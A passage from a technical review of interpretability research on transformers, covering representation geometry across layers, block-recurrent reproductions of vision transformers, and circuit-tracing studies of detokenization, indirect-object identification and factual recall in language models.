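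Predicting the next token therefore doesn't require a dip. In standard transformers, the objective may still encourage one, perhaps together with causal attention. Sun and colleagues point out that only the first token is available for every prediction in a sequence, which would make it a convenient place to store a constant. This account fits Pythia, BERT and the gated models better than the objective alone does. It hasn't yet been shown to explain AIM, for which Skean and colleagues report a dip but not the lengths of individual patch vectors.

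### A peak in dimension at the same depth

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reported what looks like the opposite result. In five 32-layer language models, intrinsic dimension, a different measure of spread, rose to a peak in the intermediate layers. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B it came later, at about layers 17 to 23. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the entropy dip in two of the same five models, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B.

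Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which points vary in their immediate neighbourhood. Cheng and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbours. If points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. Doubling the number of neighbours then requires going further out by a factor of about

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d},$$

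where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. The factor is 2 for points along a line but only 1.07 for points in ten dimensions. The estimates for the language models were in the tens, although each vector has 4,096 numbers.

The two results are compatible because they come from different sets of points. Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured all the tokens within one prompt, including the first token, whose vector is very long. Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 separate passages of 20 tokens and kept only the last token of each, so their points never included a first token.

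The measures also respond differently to an outlier. Adding one extremely distant point to a cloud of 10,000 can bring the entropy close to zero but leaves nearly all the distances between neighbours unchanged. In a middle layer, one vector can therefore dominate each prompt while the vectors for different passages vary in more ways than at any other depth.

The peak in dimension appears to be related to language processing. It grew during training, and when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Passages that were close neighbours at the peak were often far apart at the first layer, so the model had evidently regrouped them. The peak also roughly marked the depth at which probes for syntax and meaning began to do reasonably well. Language processing is therefore a more natural explanation than compression for why intermediate layers are good at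 summarising texts.

Cheng and colleagues note that in 2023 Valeriani and colleagues found a similar early peak, followed by a valley, in vision and protein transformers. Valeriani and colleagues had preliminary evidence that the valley holds the most meaningful content, whereas Cheng and colleagues place the first semantic processing of text at the peak.

### Cliff, plateau and climb in vision transformers

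*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) proposes a three-phase pattern for ViTs, based on the average cosine similarity between pairs of patches in an image. This similarity drops when the model adds position vectors to the patches (the cliff), stays low through the middle layers (the plateau), and rises in the last few (the climb). Cosine similarity depends on the directions of the patch vectors but not their lengths. A centred version of the measure first subtracts the image's average patch vector from every patch. The table gives both versions for the three models in the study.

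| Point in the network | ViT-S raw | ViT-S centred | ViT-B raw | ViT-B centred | ViT-L raw | ViT-L centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding position vectors | 0.325 | 0.020 | 0.540 | 0.021 | 0.295 | 0.021 |
| After adding position vectors | 0.191 | −0.002 | 0.210 | −0.005 | 0.059 | −0.005 |
| Layer 7 of 12, or 13 of 24 | 0.242 | 0.084 | 0.238 | 0.014 | 0.198 | 0.023 |
| Last layer | 0.517 | 0.012 | 0.686 | 0.005 | 0.481 | 0.111 |

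The raw figures fit the pattern reasonably well, apart from a brief rise after the first layer in the two smaller models. But Krishna Kumar bases the pattern on the centred figures, which rise towards the end only in ViT-L. In ViT-S they peak at layer 7 and then fall. In ViT-B, Krishna Kumar counts all 12 layers as part of the plateau, so there are no layers left in which a rise could follow it.

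The centred measure is also hard to interpret because centred vectors add up to zero. If all $N$ of them have the same length, their average pairwise similarity is exactly $-1/(N-1)$, whatever the image shows. For 196 patches this is −0.005, the value that ViT-B and ViT-L reach after the cliff. A higher value is possible only if some centred vectors are longer than others. A few very long patches would have this effect, because they shift the average towards themselves, so the remaining patches, once centred, all point away from them. The rise in ViT-L may therefore reflect uneven lengths rather than patches becoming more alike.

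The rise in the raw figures is more convincing, and it agrees with Vilas and colleagues' finding that both object and background patches come to favour the correct class in deep layers, which would give the patches a shared direction. Over the last three layers of ViT-S, the accuracy of a probe on the CLS token rose from 46% to 79%, consistent with the steady gains Skean and colleagues saw in image models without an autoregressive objective.

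To test the cliff, Krishna Kumar changed the strength of the position vectors in the trained models. Accuracy was near chance without them and best at about their normal strength. This confirms that the models need the position vectors they were trained with, but it doesn't show that the drop in similarity is itself useful. The evidence for the other phases comes from observing frozen models, and Krishna Kumar describes the study's claims as correlational.

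Measured by raw cosine similarity, patch vectors point in the most varied directions through the early and middle layers and become more alike at the end. This is not a compression valley, but cosine similarity cannot detect one caused by a long vector. Making one patch vector 100 times longer would leave every cosine similarity unchanged but reduce the entropy to almost zero.

Some vision transformers also have such vectors. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in many of the ViTs they examined, though less often than in language models. They occurred at fixed positions within the vector, as in language models, but on patches that varied from image to image. The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applies to any set of vectors, so a long enough patch vector must lower the entropy of a ViT's representations too. If the other 196 token vectors are equally long, a vector must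 be 14 times as long as each of them to account for half the total squared length. At 100 times as long, it accounts for 98%.

It is still uncertain whether real ViTs have a dip of this kind. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues experimented only on GPT-style language models. Sun and colleagues described massive activations in ViTs, and Krishna Kumar reported similarity scores, but neither reported the entropy. If a ViT trained on labels did show the dip, next-item prediction would be neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

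## Replacing many layers of a vision transformer with a few repeated ones

The cosine similarity between a token's vectors at two layers shows how far the layers in between have turned the vector. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) measured this for every pair of layers in a varied set of ViTs. In each model, the layers fell into a few blocks, meaning runs of adjacent layers whose vectors resemble one another more than they resemble those outside the run. Jacobs and colleagues proposed that the layers in a block repeat roughly the same computation. To test this, they trained a copy of DINOv2 in which two to four layers, applied repeatedly, replace the original 12.

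### From similar vectors to a claim about computation

Similar vectors are poor evidence of similar computation, because each layer only adds to what is already in the residual stream. Suppose a token's vector has length 10, and each of the next seven layers adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The seven additions have nothing in common, yet the cosine similarity between the vector before them and the vector after them is

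$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 7}} \approx 0.97$$

Jacobs and colleagues recognise this problem, so their block-recurrent hypothesis is about what the layers compute. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the vectors of all the tokens of image $x$ after layer $\ell$. A trained ViT satisfies the hypothesis with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every depth $\ell$, there are $k$ shared layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$, with $k$ much smaller than $\ell$, and repeat counts $n_1, \dots, n_k$ that add up to $\ell$, such that

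$$\mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert f_\ell(x) - \left(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \dots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\right)(x) \right\rVert_F \le \varepsilon$$

Here $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means $B_j$ applied $n_j$ times in succession, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences over all tokens and dimensions. Because the condition covers every depth, it rules out a copy that produces the right final vectors through different intermediate ones. The copy must also require as much computation as the original. But the definition sets no value for $\varepsilon$ and no firm limit on $k$, so models satisfy it to varying degrees.

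### Finding the boundaries

To decide which layers share weights, Jacobs and colleagues used a version of max-cut, a standard problem of dividing a network into groups. Let $S_{pq}$ be the average cosine similarity between layers $p$ and $q$. A block of $n$ layers from $i$ to $j$ gets the score

$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{p=i}^{j} \sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq},$$

which is the average similarity within it. For a chosen number of blocks, the algorithm finds the boundaries with the highest total score.

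In a made-up four-layer model, layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do layers 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.5. Cutting the model in the middle gives two blocks that score 0.95 each, or 1.90 in total. Cutting it after layer 1 gives 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the middle cut scores higher.

Researchers choose the number of blocks, and the algorithm returns that many even if similarity between layers falls off smoothly with distance and the network has no natural boundaries. In DINOv2, however, the algorithm made a cut after layer 7 whether Jacobs and colleagues set the number of blocks to two, three or four.

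### Training the repeated copy

Jacobs and colleagues call their copies Raptors. The three-block version takes DINOv2's patch embeddings and applies one shared layer seven times (for layers 1 to 7), a second three times (layers 8 to 10) and a third twice (layers 11 and 12). It therefore runs 12 steps with only three sets of weights. If $a_\ell$ stands for DINOv2's vectors after layer $\ell$ and $\tilde a_\ell$ for the copy's, training minimises

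$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \lVert \tilde a_\ell - a_\ell \rVert_F,$$

averaged over images, with separate weights for different kinds of token.

Errors build up when a layer runs on its own output. Teacher forcing avoids this during training by giving the shared layer DINOv2's correct vectors as input at every step. But a three-block copy trained only this way classified 3.9% of ImageNet images correctly, because its training inputs had never included its own errors. Adding training on its own outputs raised the figure to 72.7%. In the full procedure, each shared layer first trains separately for 20 epochs, with teacher forcing phased out over the first 5. All the layers then train together for another 20 epochs.

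The table gives the results of training simple output layers on the frozen models. Segmentation labels every pixel with a category, and its score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. In the depth task, the model estimates how far away each point in a room is.

| Model | Layers covered by each shared layer | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
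|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, two blocks | 1–7, 8–12 | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, three blocks | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, four blocks | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small | no sharing | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base (the original) | no sharing | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks keep 96% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet, and three keep 98%. An earlier version of the paper, *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, gave 94% for two blocks in its December 2025 abstract. With two blocks, the error rate rises from 15.5% to 18.8%, or about a fifth more mistakes, so the loss is larger than these percentages make it look.

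The copies do worse on tasks that depend on patches. Even with four blocks, Raptor falls behind the small DINOv2 on segmentation and depth estimation, although it easily beats that model on classification. Jacobs and colleagues gave the CLS token extra weight in training, which may explain part of the difference. The copies' vectors in the intermediate layers also only approximate DINOv2's, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees).

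### Do the boundaries matter?

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether it matters where the layers are divided into blocks. If any division worked equally well, we would learn little from the blocks about how a ViT processes images. Using a ViT fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, they trained Raptors with the max-cut boundaries and with random ones. The max-cut versions were often more than one standard deviation better than the random average. This advantage is modest, since about one in six values from a normal distribution lies that far above the mean.

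Another experiment replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 itself with copies of its other layers. Accuracy held up when the copy came from the same block as the layer it replaced, but collapsed when it came from a different block. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because it uses the original weights without retraining.

There are two other possible explanations. First, layers in the same block are also closer together on average, and Lad and colleagues found that language models still work when neighbouring layers are swapped. A stricter test would compare replacements at equal distances, such as layer 6 and layer 8 as substitutes for layer 7. Second, some layers may hardly matter. If DINOv2 still works with layer 5 deleted, putting layer 4 in its place may do no harm either, even if the two compute different things. Jacobs and colleagues compared the two kinds of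 replacement with each other but not with deletion.

Differences in scale might partly explain the collapse between blocks. Vectors in DINOv2 grow longer with depth, and late layers add much larger vectors than early ones. A late layer placed near the start could therefore overwhelm the residual stream, even if its output pointed in a useful direction.

### Stochastic depth and training

Stochastic depth is a training method that skips each layer at random with some probability $p$. Each layer has to function whether or not the previous one ran, which encourages neighbouring layers to do interchangeable work. Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs from scratch on CIFAR-100 at different values of $p$, leaving out the runs above 0.6 because their training was abnormal. As $p$ rose, the vectors at different layers became more alike, a three-block Raptor reproduced them more accurately, and the ViTs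 classified images better.

Since the researchers set $p$ themselves, this is good evidence that stochastic depth makes layers more alike and easier to copy. It is less clear whether it creates phases, because making all the layers more alike could blur the boundaries between blocks as easily as sharpen them.

In the same experiments, Raptor reproduced an untrained ViT, with random weights, better than a trained one. An untrained network has learned no stages, so a network that is easy to copy with repeated layers hasn't necessarily learned any. Jacobs and colleagues also deliberately trained another ViT for too long. The copies stayed accurate until the model began to overfit and then got worse, especially for the CLS token. They conclude that the block structure comes partly from the residual architecture and partly from training.

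### CLS and patch tokens in the late layers

A single set of boundaries may also hide differences between tokens. Jacobs and colleagues measured how far each token's vector turns from one layer to the next,

$$s_\ell = \arccos\left(\hat x_{\ell+1} \cdot \hat x_\ell\right),$$

where $\hat x_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ scaled to length one. They took these measurements on DINOv2-Giant, a much larger model than the one they copied. It has four register tokens, extra learned tokens that, like CLS, belong to no part of the image. The registers turned least and the patches somewhat more, while the CLS token turned sharply in the late layers. A small disturbance added late in the network also changed its final direction more than one added earlier.

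Over the same layers, the changes to the patches' directions became more parallel, and the changes across all tokens came to occupy only about six effective dimensions. This fits Krishna Kumar's finding that patch vectors in other ViTs become more alike in the last layers. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the CLS token is collecting information from the whole image at this point.

The last block may thus contain two kinds of change. The boundaries probably reflect the patches more than the CLS token, because DINOv2 divides a 224×224-pixel image into 256 patches and adds only one CLS token. If every token counts equally in the similarity matrix, a sudden change in the CLS token's direction barely affects the matrix.

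Jacobs and colleagues also point out that the turning speed jumps at the block boundaries. This adds little evidence for phases, because the speed is computed from the cosine similarity of adjacent layers, and the max-cut algorithm uses those same similarities to place the boundaries. A layer that turns the vectors sharply will therefore tend to produce both a jump in speed and a boundary.

### How much the shared layers really share

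In the formal definition, a shared layer is identical each time it runs. Raptor's shared layers are not quite identical, because a small network adjusts them according to depth. Leaving out the usual rescaling, step $z$ computes

$$\begin{aligned}
x' &= x + s_{\text{attn}}(z) \odot \text{Attention}(x) \\
x'' &= x' + s_{\text{mlp}}(z) \odot \text{MLP}(x') \\
y &= s_{\text{out}}(z) \odot x''
\end{aligned}$$

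where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The small network has about 40,000 weights for each shared layer, compared with about 7 million in the layer itself, so it can't store a separate layer for every step. It can still change what a step does. If the factors in $s_{\text{attn}}$ were close to zero at one step and large at another, the same layer would ignore the other tokens in one case and mix them heavily in the other.

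Adding this depth scaling raised the three-block copy's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%. But Jacobs and colleagues measured the gain before training the shared layers together, which later added 5.7 points, so removing depth scaling from a finished Raptor might lower its accuracy by more or less than 2.5 points. They have shown that a few layers can be reused with small adjustments for depth, which is a slightly weaker claim than the hypothesis.

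Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos trained a ViT that applies a single layer 12 times (*One Block, Multiple Depths*, October 2026). The plainest version makes no such adjustments. The layer receives no information about depth, and training compares only its final vectors with DINOv2's. This version reached 79.4% accuracy on ImageNet, which is 94% of DINOv2's accuracy.

This supports the view that a ViT can do much of its computation by repeating layers. It also makes Raptor's scores weaker evidence that DINOv2 has two distinct phases, because one repeated layer keeps 94% of the accuracy and two keep 96%.

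The remaining gap suggests that different depths need different operations. Bulat and colleagues' full model, reViT, stores several MLPs and uses a weighted average of their weights at each step, in proportions that depend only on depth. The attention weights stay the same throughout. Accuracy rose to 82.2% with two stored MLPs, 83.5% with four and 83.9% with eight. Bulat and colleagues also checked which DINOv2 layer each step's vectors resembled most. The closest match never went past layer 7 for the plain repeated layer, but it advanced to layer 12 for the version with eight MLPs.

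Each stored MLP dominated one continuous range of depths. This is to be expected, because a small network computes the mixture from depth alone, and the output of such a network will usually vary smoothly. The ranges are therefore only weak evidence that the model developed distinct phases without having them imposed. The order of the MLPs did matter. In the version with four, reassigning them to different depths reduced the similarity between reViT's final vectors and DINOv2's from 0.79 to an average of 0.21. Yet removing a single MLP usually did less damage than a random change of the same size to the weights, so each MLP can't simply correspond to a separate step.

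Bulat and colleagues also trained models from scratch on labelled images, without DINOv2 as a guide. At the base size, the plain repeated layer reached 76.4%, while an ordinary ViT reached 82.8%. A Raptor-style model with four shared layers matched the ordinary ViT, and reViT with four MLPs reached 83.0%. A ViT of this size therefore doesn't need 12 distinct layers to classify images well.

### Possible reuse and actual reuse

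None of these models shows that DINOv2 itself repeats a computation. Training gave the shared layers new weights chosen to make repetition work, and DINOv2 may reach similar vectors through 12 different operations. Jacobs and colleagues accurately describe Raptor as an "existence proof". They also derive a limit on the complexity of a ViT's computation, but the proof assumes an exact copy, and Raptor is far from exact.

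Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, argue that recurrence is an "overly specific interpretation" of the blocks. They say a series of independent layers that each make a small change would give the same pattern of similarity, as in the invented example with seven unrelated additions. They therefore trained a single layer, applied only once, to replace a whole block. The table compares this approach with Raptor and with a pruning method that keeps the first six layers of the original, regardless of where the blocks begin and end. The figures are percentages on ImageNet.

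| Original model | Intact, 12 layers | Raptor, six shared layers repeated | One layer per block, six in all | First six layers, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 |

Running each layer once worked about as well as repeating it and needed half the computation, so this level of accuracy doesn't require repetition. The last column also gives reason for caution about the block boundaries, because six layers trained to imitate a larger model do fairly well even when their design ignores that model's blocks.

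But six blocks in a 12-layer model average only two layers each, and replacing two layers with one is much easier than replacing layers 1 to 7, as Raptor's first shared layer does. With five layers, repetition was one point better on DINOv2 (83.4% against 82.4%). It also helped with segmentation, where Raptor scored 44.2 and the single-step version 42.9, although both were well below the original's 47.3. Tomar and colleagues conclude that patch-based tasks benefit from more of the intermediate steps.

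The evidence for phases is stronger than the evidence for repetition within them. Similarity matrices and experiments replacing DINOv2's own layers both suggest that processing changes along the network, and reViT needed different MLPs to match DINOv2 through to its last layer. The phases are identified only by their position, such as layers 8 to 10, and their functions remain unknown, whereas the perceptual and relational stages that Lepori and colleagues describe are named for what they do. Dorszewski and colleagues found that neurons responding to objects became much more common at the very end of DINOv2. This increase might correspond to the block formed by layers 11 and 12, but the match in depth could be a coincidence.

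### Repeated layers in language models

Bulat and colleagues trace the use of repeated layers in language models to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and to ALBERT, a relative of BERT that shares weights across its layers. Both models can process text with repeated layers, but their designers built in the repetition, so they aren't evidence that ordinary language models develop it in training.

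*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* examines language models that run some of their layers in a loop. Each pass through a loop refined the vectors slightly, while the vectors drifted further from one block to the next. With more passes, the changes became smaller and closer to perpendicular to one another. The same weights can therefore produce changes that look unrelated, and unrelated layers can also produce vectors that look alike.

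The evidence for ordinary language models is indirect. Csordás and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model seemed to spread a smaller one's computation over more layers. This is consistent with neighbouring layers doing similar work, but the experiment did not test whether one layer could replace several.

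## Tracing components in language models

The experiments with repeated layers divide a vision transformer into phases but don't show what happens in each one. In language models, researchers have traced the answers to a few narrow tasks to individual attention heads and MLPs, and worked out what each one contributes. They also tested whether later components depend on the results of earlier ones, as they must in a pipeline.

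### Joining the pieces of a word

Lad and colleagues proposed detokenization as the first of their four stages. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how it works, using words that a model can receive either whole or in pieces. The tokenizer of Llama 2 7B, their main model, has "table" as a single token, but the model can also be given "ta" and "ble". If the model joins the pieces, its vector at "ble" should end up close to its vector for the whole word. They measured this closeness as the cosine similarity between the two vectors near the top of the network, a score they call canonicity.

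The score predicts the model's behaviour well. Among the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the model's first choice for the next token matched its choice for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model suggested continuations such as "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of another word.

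To separate the work of attention from that of the MLPs, they compared words that share one piece.

| Word | Pieces | Piece in common | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | po + or | last | 0.91 |
| error | err + or | last | 0.48 |
| folder | fo + lder | first | 0.94 |
| food | fo + od | first | 0.51 |

"Poor" and "error" end in the same token, so any difference between them at that position must come from the first piece, through attention. With "folder" and "food", attention has nearly the same content to copy, so the outcome depends on how the MLPs process the different last pieces.

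Busigin and Pinter then copied one component's output from the run on the well-joined word into the run on the badly joined one, and measured how far the final vector moved towards the well-joined word. Without copying, the similarity was about 0.43, and a complete transfer would have raised it to 0.95. For pairs like "poor" and "error", copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of this gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71. For pairs like "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer, which fits Lad and colleagues' view that the first layer completes the embedding and that joining starts just after it.

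Three attention heads in layer 1 accounted for most of the attention effect, together closing 39% of the gap. The vectors they add point only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word (cosine similarity 0.05). The heads therefore add a weak signal about the first piece, which the MLP combines with the last piece.

The joining is less confined to layer 1 than these figures suggest. Setting that layer's MLP output to zero lowered canonicity only from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the MLP in layer 0 did about as much damage. Longer words also need more layers, partly because the middle pieces relay information from the first piece to the last. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces at layer 2, canonicity fell by 9% in three-piece words and by 21% in five-piece words. Even in six-piece words, the last vector held most of the necessary information by layer 6.

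They found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs in twelve models from eight families, concentrated in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. The depth depended on how the model represents word order. Models with rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into the attention calculation, took one to five layers to close 80% of the gap, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten. The two steps therefore generalize across models more than their location in layer 1 does.

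Busigin and Pinter also used an early layer to predict whether the joining would succeed. They subtracted the average vector of badly joined words from that of well-joined words and used the resulting direction as a probe. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the probe's AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen well-joined word scores higher than a randomly chosen badly joined one) was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. The test left out the middle 60% of words, which are probably the hardest to classify.

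Each of these words has a single-token form, which was the basis for comparison. Rare names that a tokenizer always splits have no such form, so it is still unknown whether models join their tokens in the same way.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the mechanism without running a model at all. In the first layer of GPT-2, a token's vector is simply its word embedding $e$ plus its position vector $p$. If $W$ is the matrix a head uses to match tokens, the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ expands into

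$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top,$$

leaving out the rescaling and two terms that come from biases. The first term measures how well two tokens match regardless of where they are. For the piece "iens", one head gave "sap" the highest value of all 50,257 vocabulary entries and "Al" the second highest, as in "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", its top five included Peter, Jesse and Michael. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so together the weights direct attention to neighbours that are likely to form a word or name.

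This analysis explains where the head attends but not how an MLP then joins the pieces. It also bears on why the two groups of models differ. Busigin and Pinter suspect that models with learned position vectors take longer because they first have to identify the immediately preceding token. GPT-2 has such vectors, yet its first layer already favours nearby tokens. If their explanation is right, the difficulty must be in picking out the exact token.

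### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the examples. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher, which makes that name about 35 times as probable as the other.

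Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out most of this task. Its main steps are the following.

| Heads | Token at which they act | What they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | second "John" | first "John", or the word after it | a signal that the name is a repeat, and its earlier position |
| Inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | information that turns the name movers away from "John" |
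| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer using path patching. They took replacement values from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, with no name repeated. Replacing the direct contribution of three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the score for the correct name most. On average, these "name mover" heads put 59% of their attention on that name. The researchers also multiplied name vectors by each head's output matrix to test what it would copy. For the name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

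Next they searched for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found four "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8. When they patched the route from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". This is direct evidence that the name movers depend on the inhibition heads.

The inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect the repeat. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with values from sentences with different position information. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Values from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the name occurred earlier, rather than which name it was.

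To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. But a smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head fell short by only about 0.1. A high faithfulness score evidently doesn't guarantee that researchers have found every component involved.

They therefore added a test of completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then removing any set of heads $K$ from both should have a similar effect, so that

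$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. It did when they chose $K$ at random or removed one type of head at a time. When they searched for the worst cases, however, the difference reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole preference for the correct name. The circuit also says little about the MLPs. GPT-2 could do the task without any one of the later MLPs but not without all of them.

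All the main experiments used sentences from 15 templates, and the strategy was less reliable after a small change in wording. In one variation, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John gives someone a bottle of milk. Both names now occur twice, so repetition no longer identifies the right answer. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23% of such examples, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. Knowing the circuit helped the researchers construct these failures, although they say one could have found them without it. They could not fully explain the failures either, because the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happened in the original templates.

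*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tests GPT-2 small on this task again and reports 79.7% accuracy. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% measured only how often the model ranked the correct name above the other, so the figures may not be comparable. The newer study deliberately includes examples the model gets wrong, whereas the 2022 circuit mainly explains how the model reaches correct answers. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name.

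### Recalling a fact

The indirect-object task needs no outside knowledge, because the answer is in the sentence. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL supplies a missing fact, such as "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the normal run, the researchers record all the internal vectors.
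2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one vector back to its normal value.

The effect of a vector $h$ is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, } h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

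Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject ("le", if the tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le") recovered 8.7 points. At this token, MLPs contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, in higher layers.

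Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early layers work through the later MLPs. They repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs at the subject's last token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one from higher layers still helped. The middle-layer MLPs therefore use information about the subject from earlier layers, and their output helps the model produce the answer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J. It also reports that early attention has a strong effect at the subject's last token, probably because it gathers the pieces of the name. If so, factual recall directly uses the output of detokenization.

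Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there to the answer. In their example, "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is ownership and the answer is "Apple". They describe three steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of "Beats Music" with many facts about the company.
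2. Attention carries the relation from "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in higher layers extract "Apple" from the enriched vector.

Geva and colleagues examined the first step by applying the logit lens to the subject's vector. In GPT-2, the high-ranking words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 words, on average, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Removing ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's position reduced this share by about 88%, while removing the same number of attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

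For the next two steps, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to chosen words in a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. The probability fell by up to 60% when they blocked the subject, and this had the greatest effect in later layers. The relation reaches the last token before the subject does, even when the prompt mentions them in a different order.

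Geva and colleagues then checked whether the information arriving from the subject was the answer itself. In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in the attention output of at least one layer. This share fell to about 30% when they blocked attention to either the subject or the remaining words, so extraction depends on both. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than copy the leading candidate. Giving the heads a less developed version of that vector, from an early layer, reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, which shows that the last step depends on the first.

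Geva and colleagues tested only prompts the model completed correctly, and nearly a third of these showed no clear extraction by attention, so their account describes a common route to a correct answer but doesn't explain the others. Blocking attention can also miss information that passed between the two positions in an earlier layer, which is why they blocked several layers at once.

It is also risky to conclude from causal tracing that a model stores a fact in a particular place. Meng and colleagues changed facts by editing the weights of one MLP in the middle layers. In a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on this test alone is little evidence of where the original fact was stored. According to Geva and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that editing weights outside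 the places tracing identifies can change a fact. Tracing can find vectors that carry information during a run, which is useful evidence for a pipeline, but it doesn't locate the weights that supplied the information. It is also imprecise about depth, because researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together.

The answer also doesn't have to come from a single chain. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend mainly to the relation and promote many possible answers of the right kind, whatever the subject. Suppose that for "The Colosseum is in the city of", one route adds 3 to the scores of "Rome" and "gladiator", and another adds 3 to "Rome" and "Paris". "Rome" then gets the highest score, 6, although neither route used the other's result. When the researchers patched the strongest relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that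 these heads don't depend on the subject, even indirectly. Preliminary results indicated that this independence was weaker in larger models.

### Combining two facts

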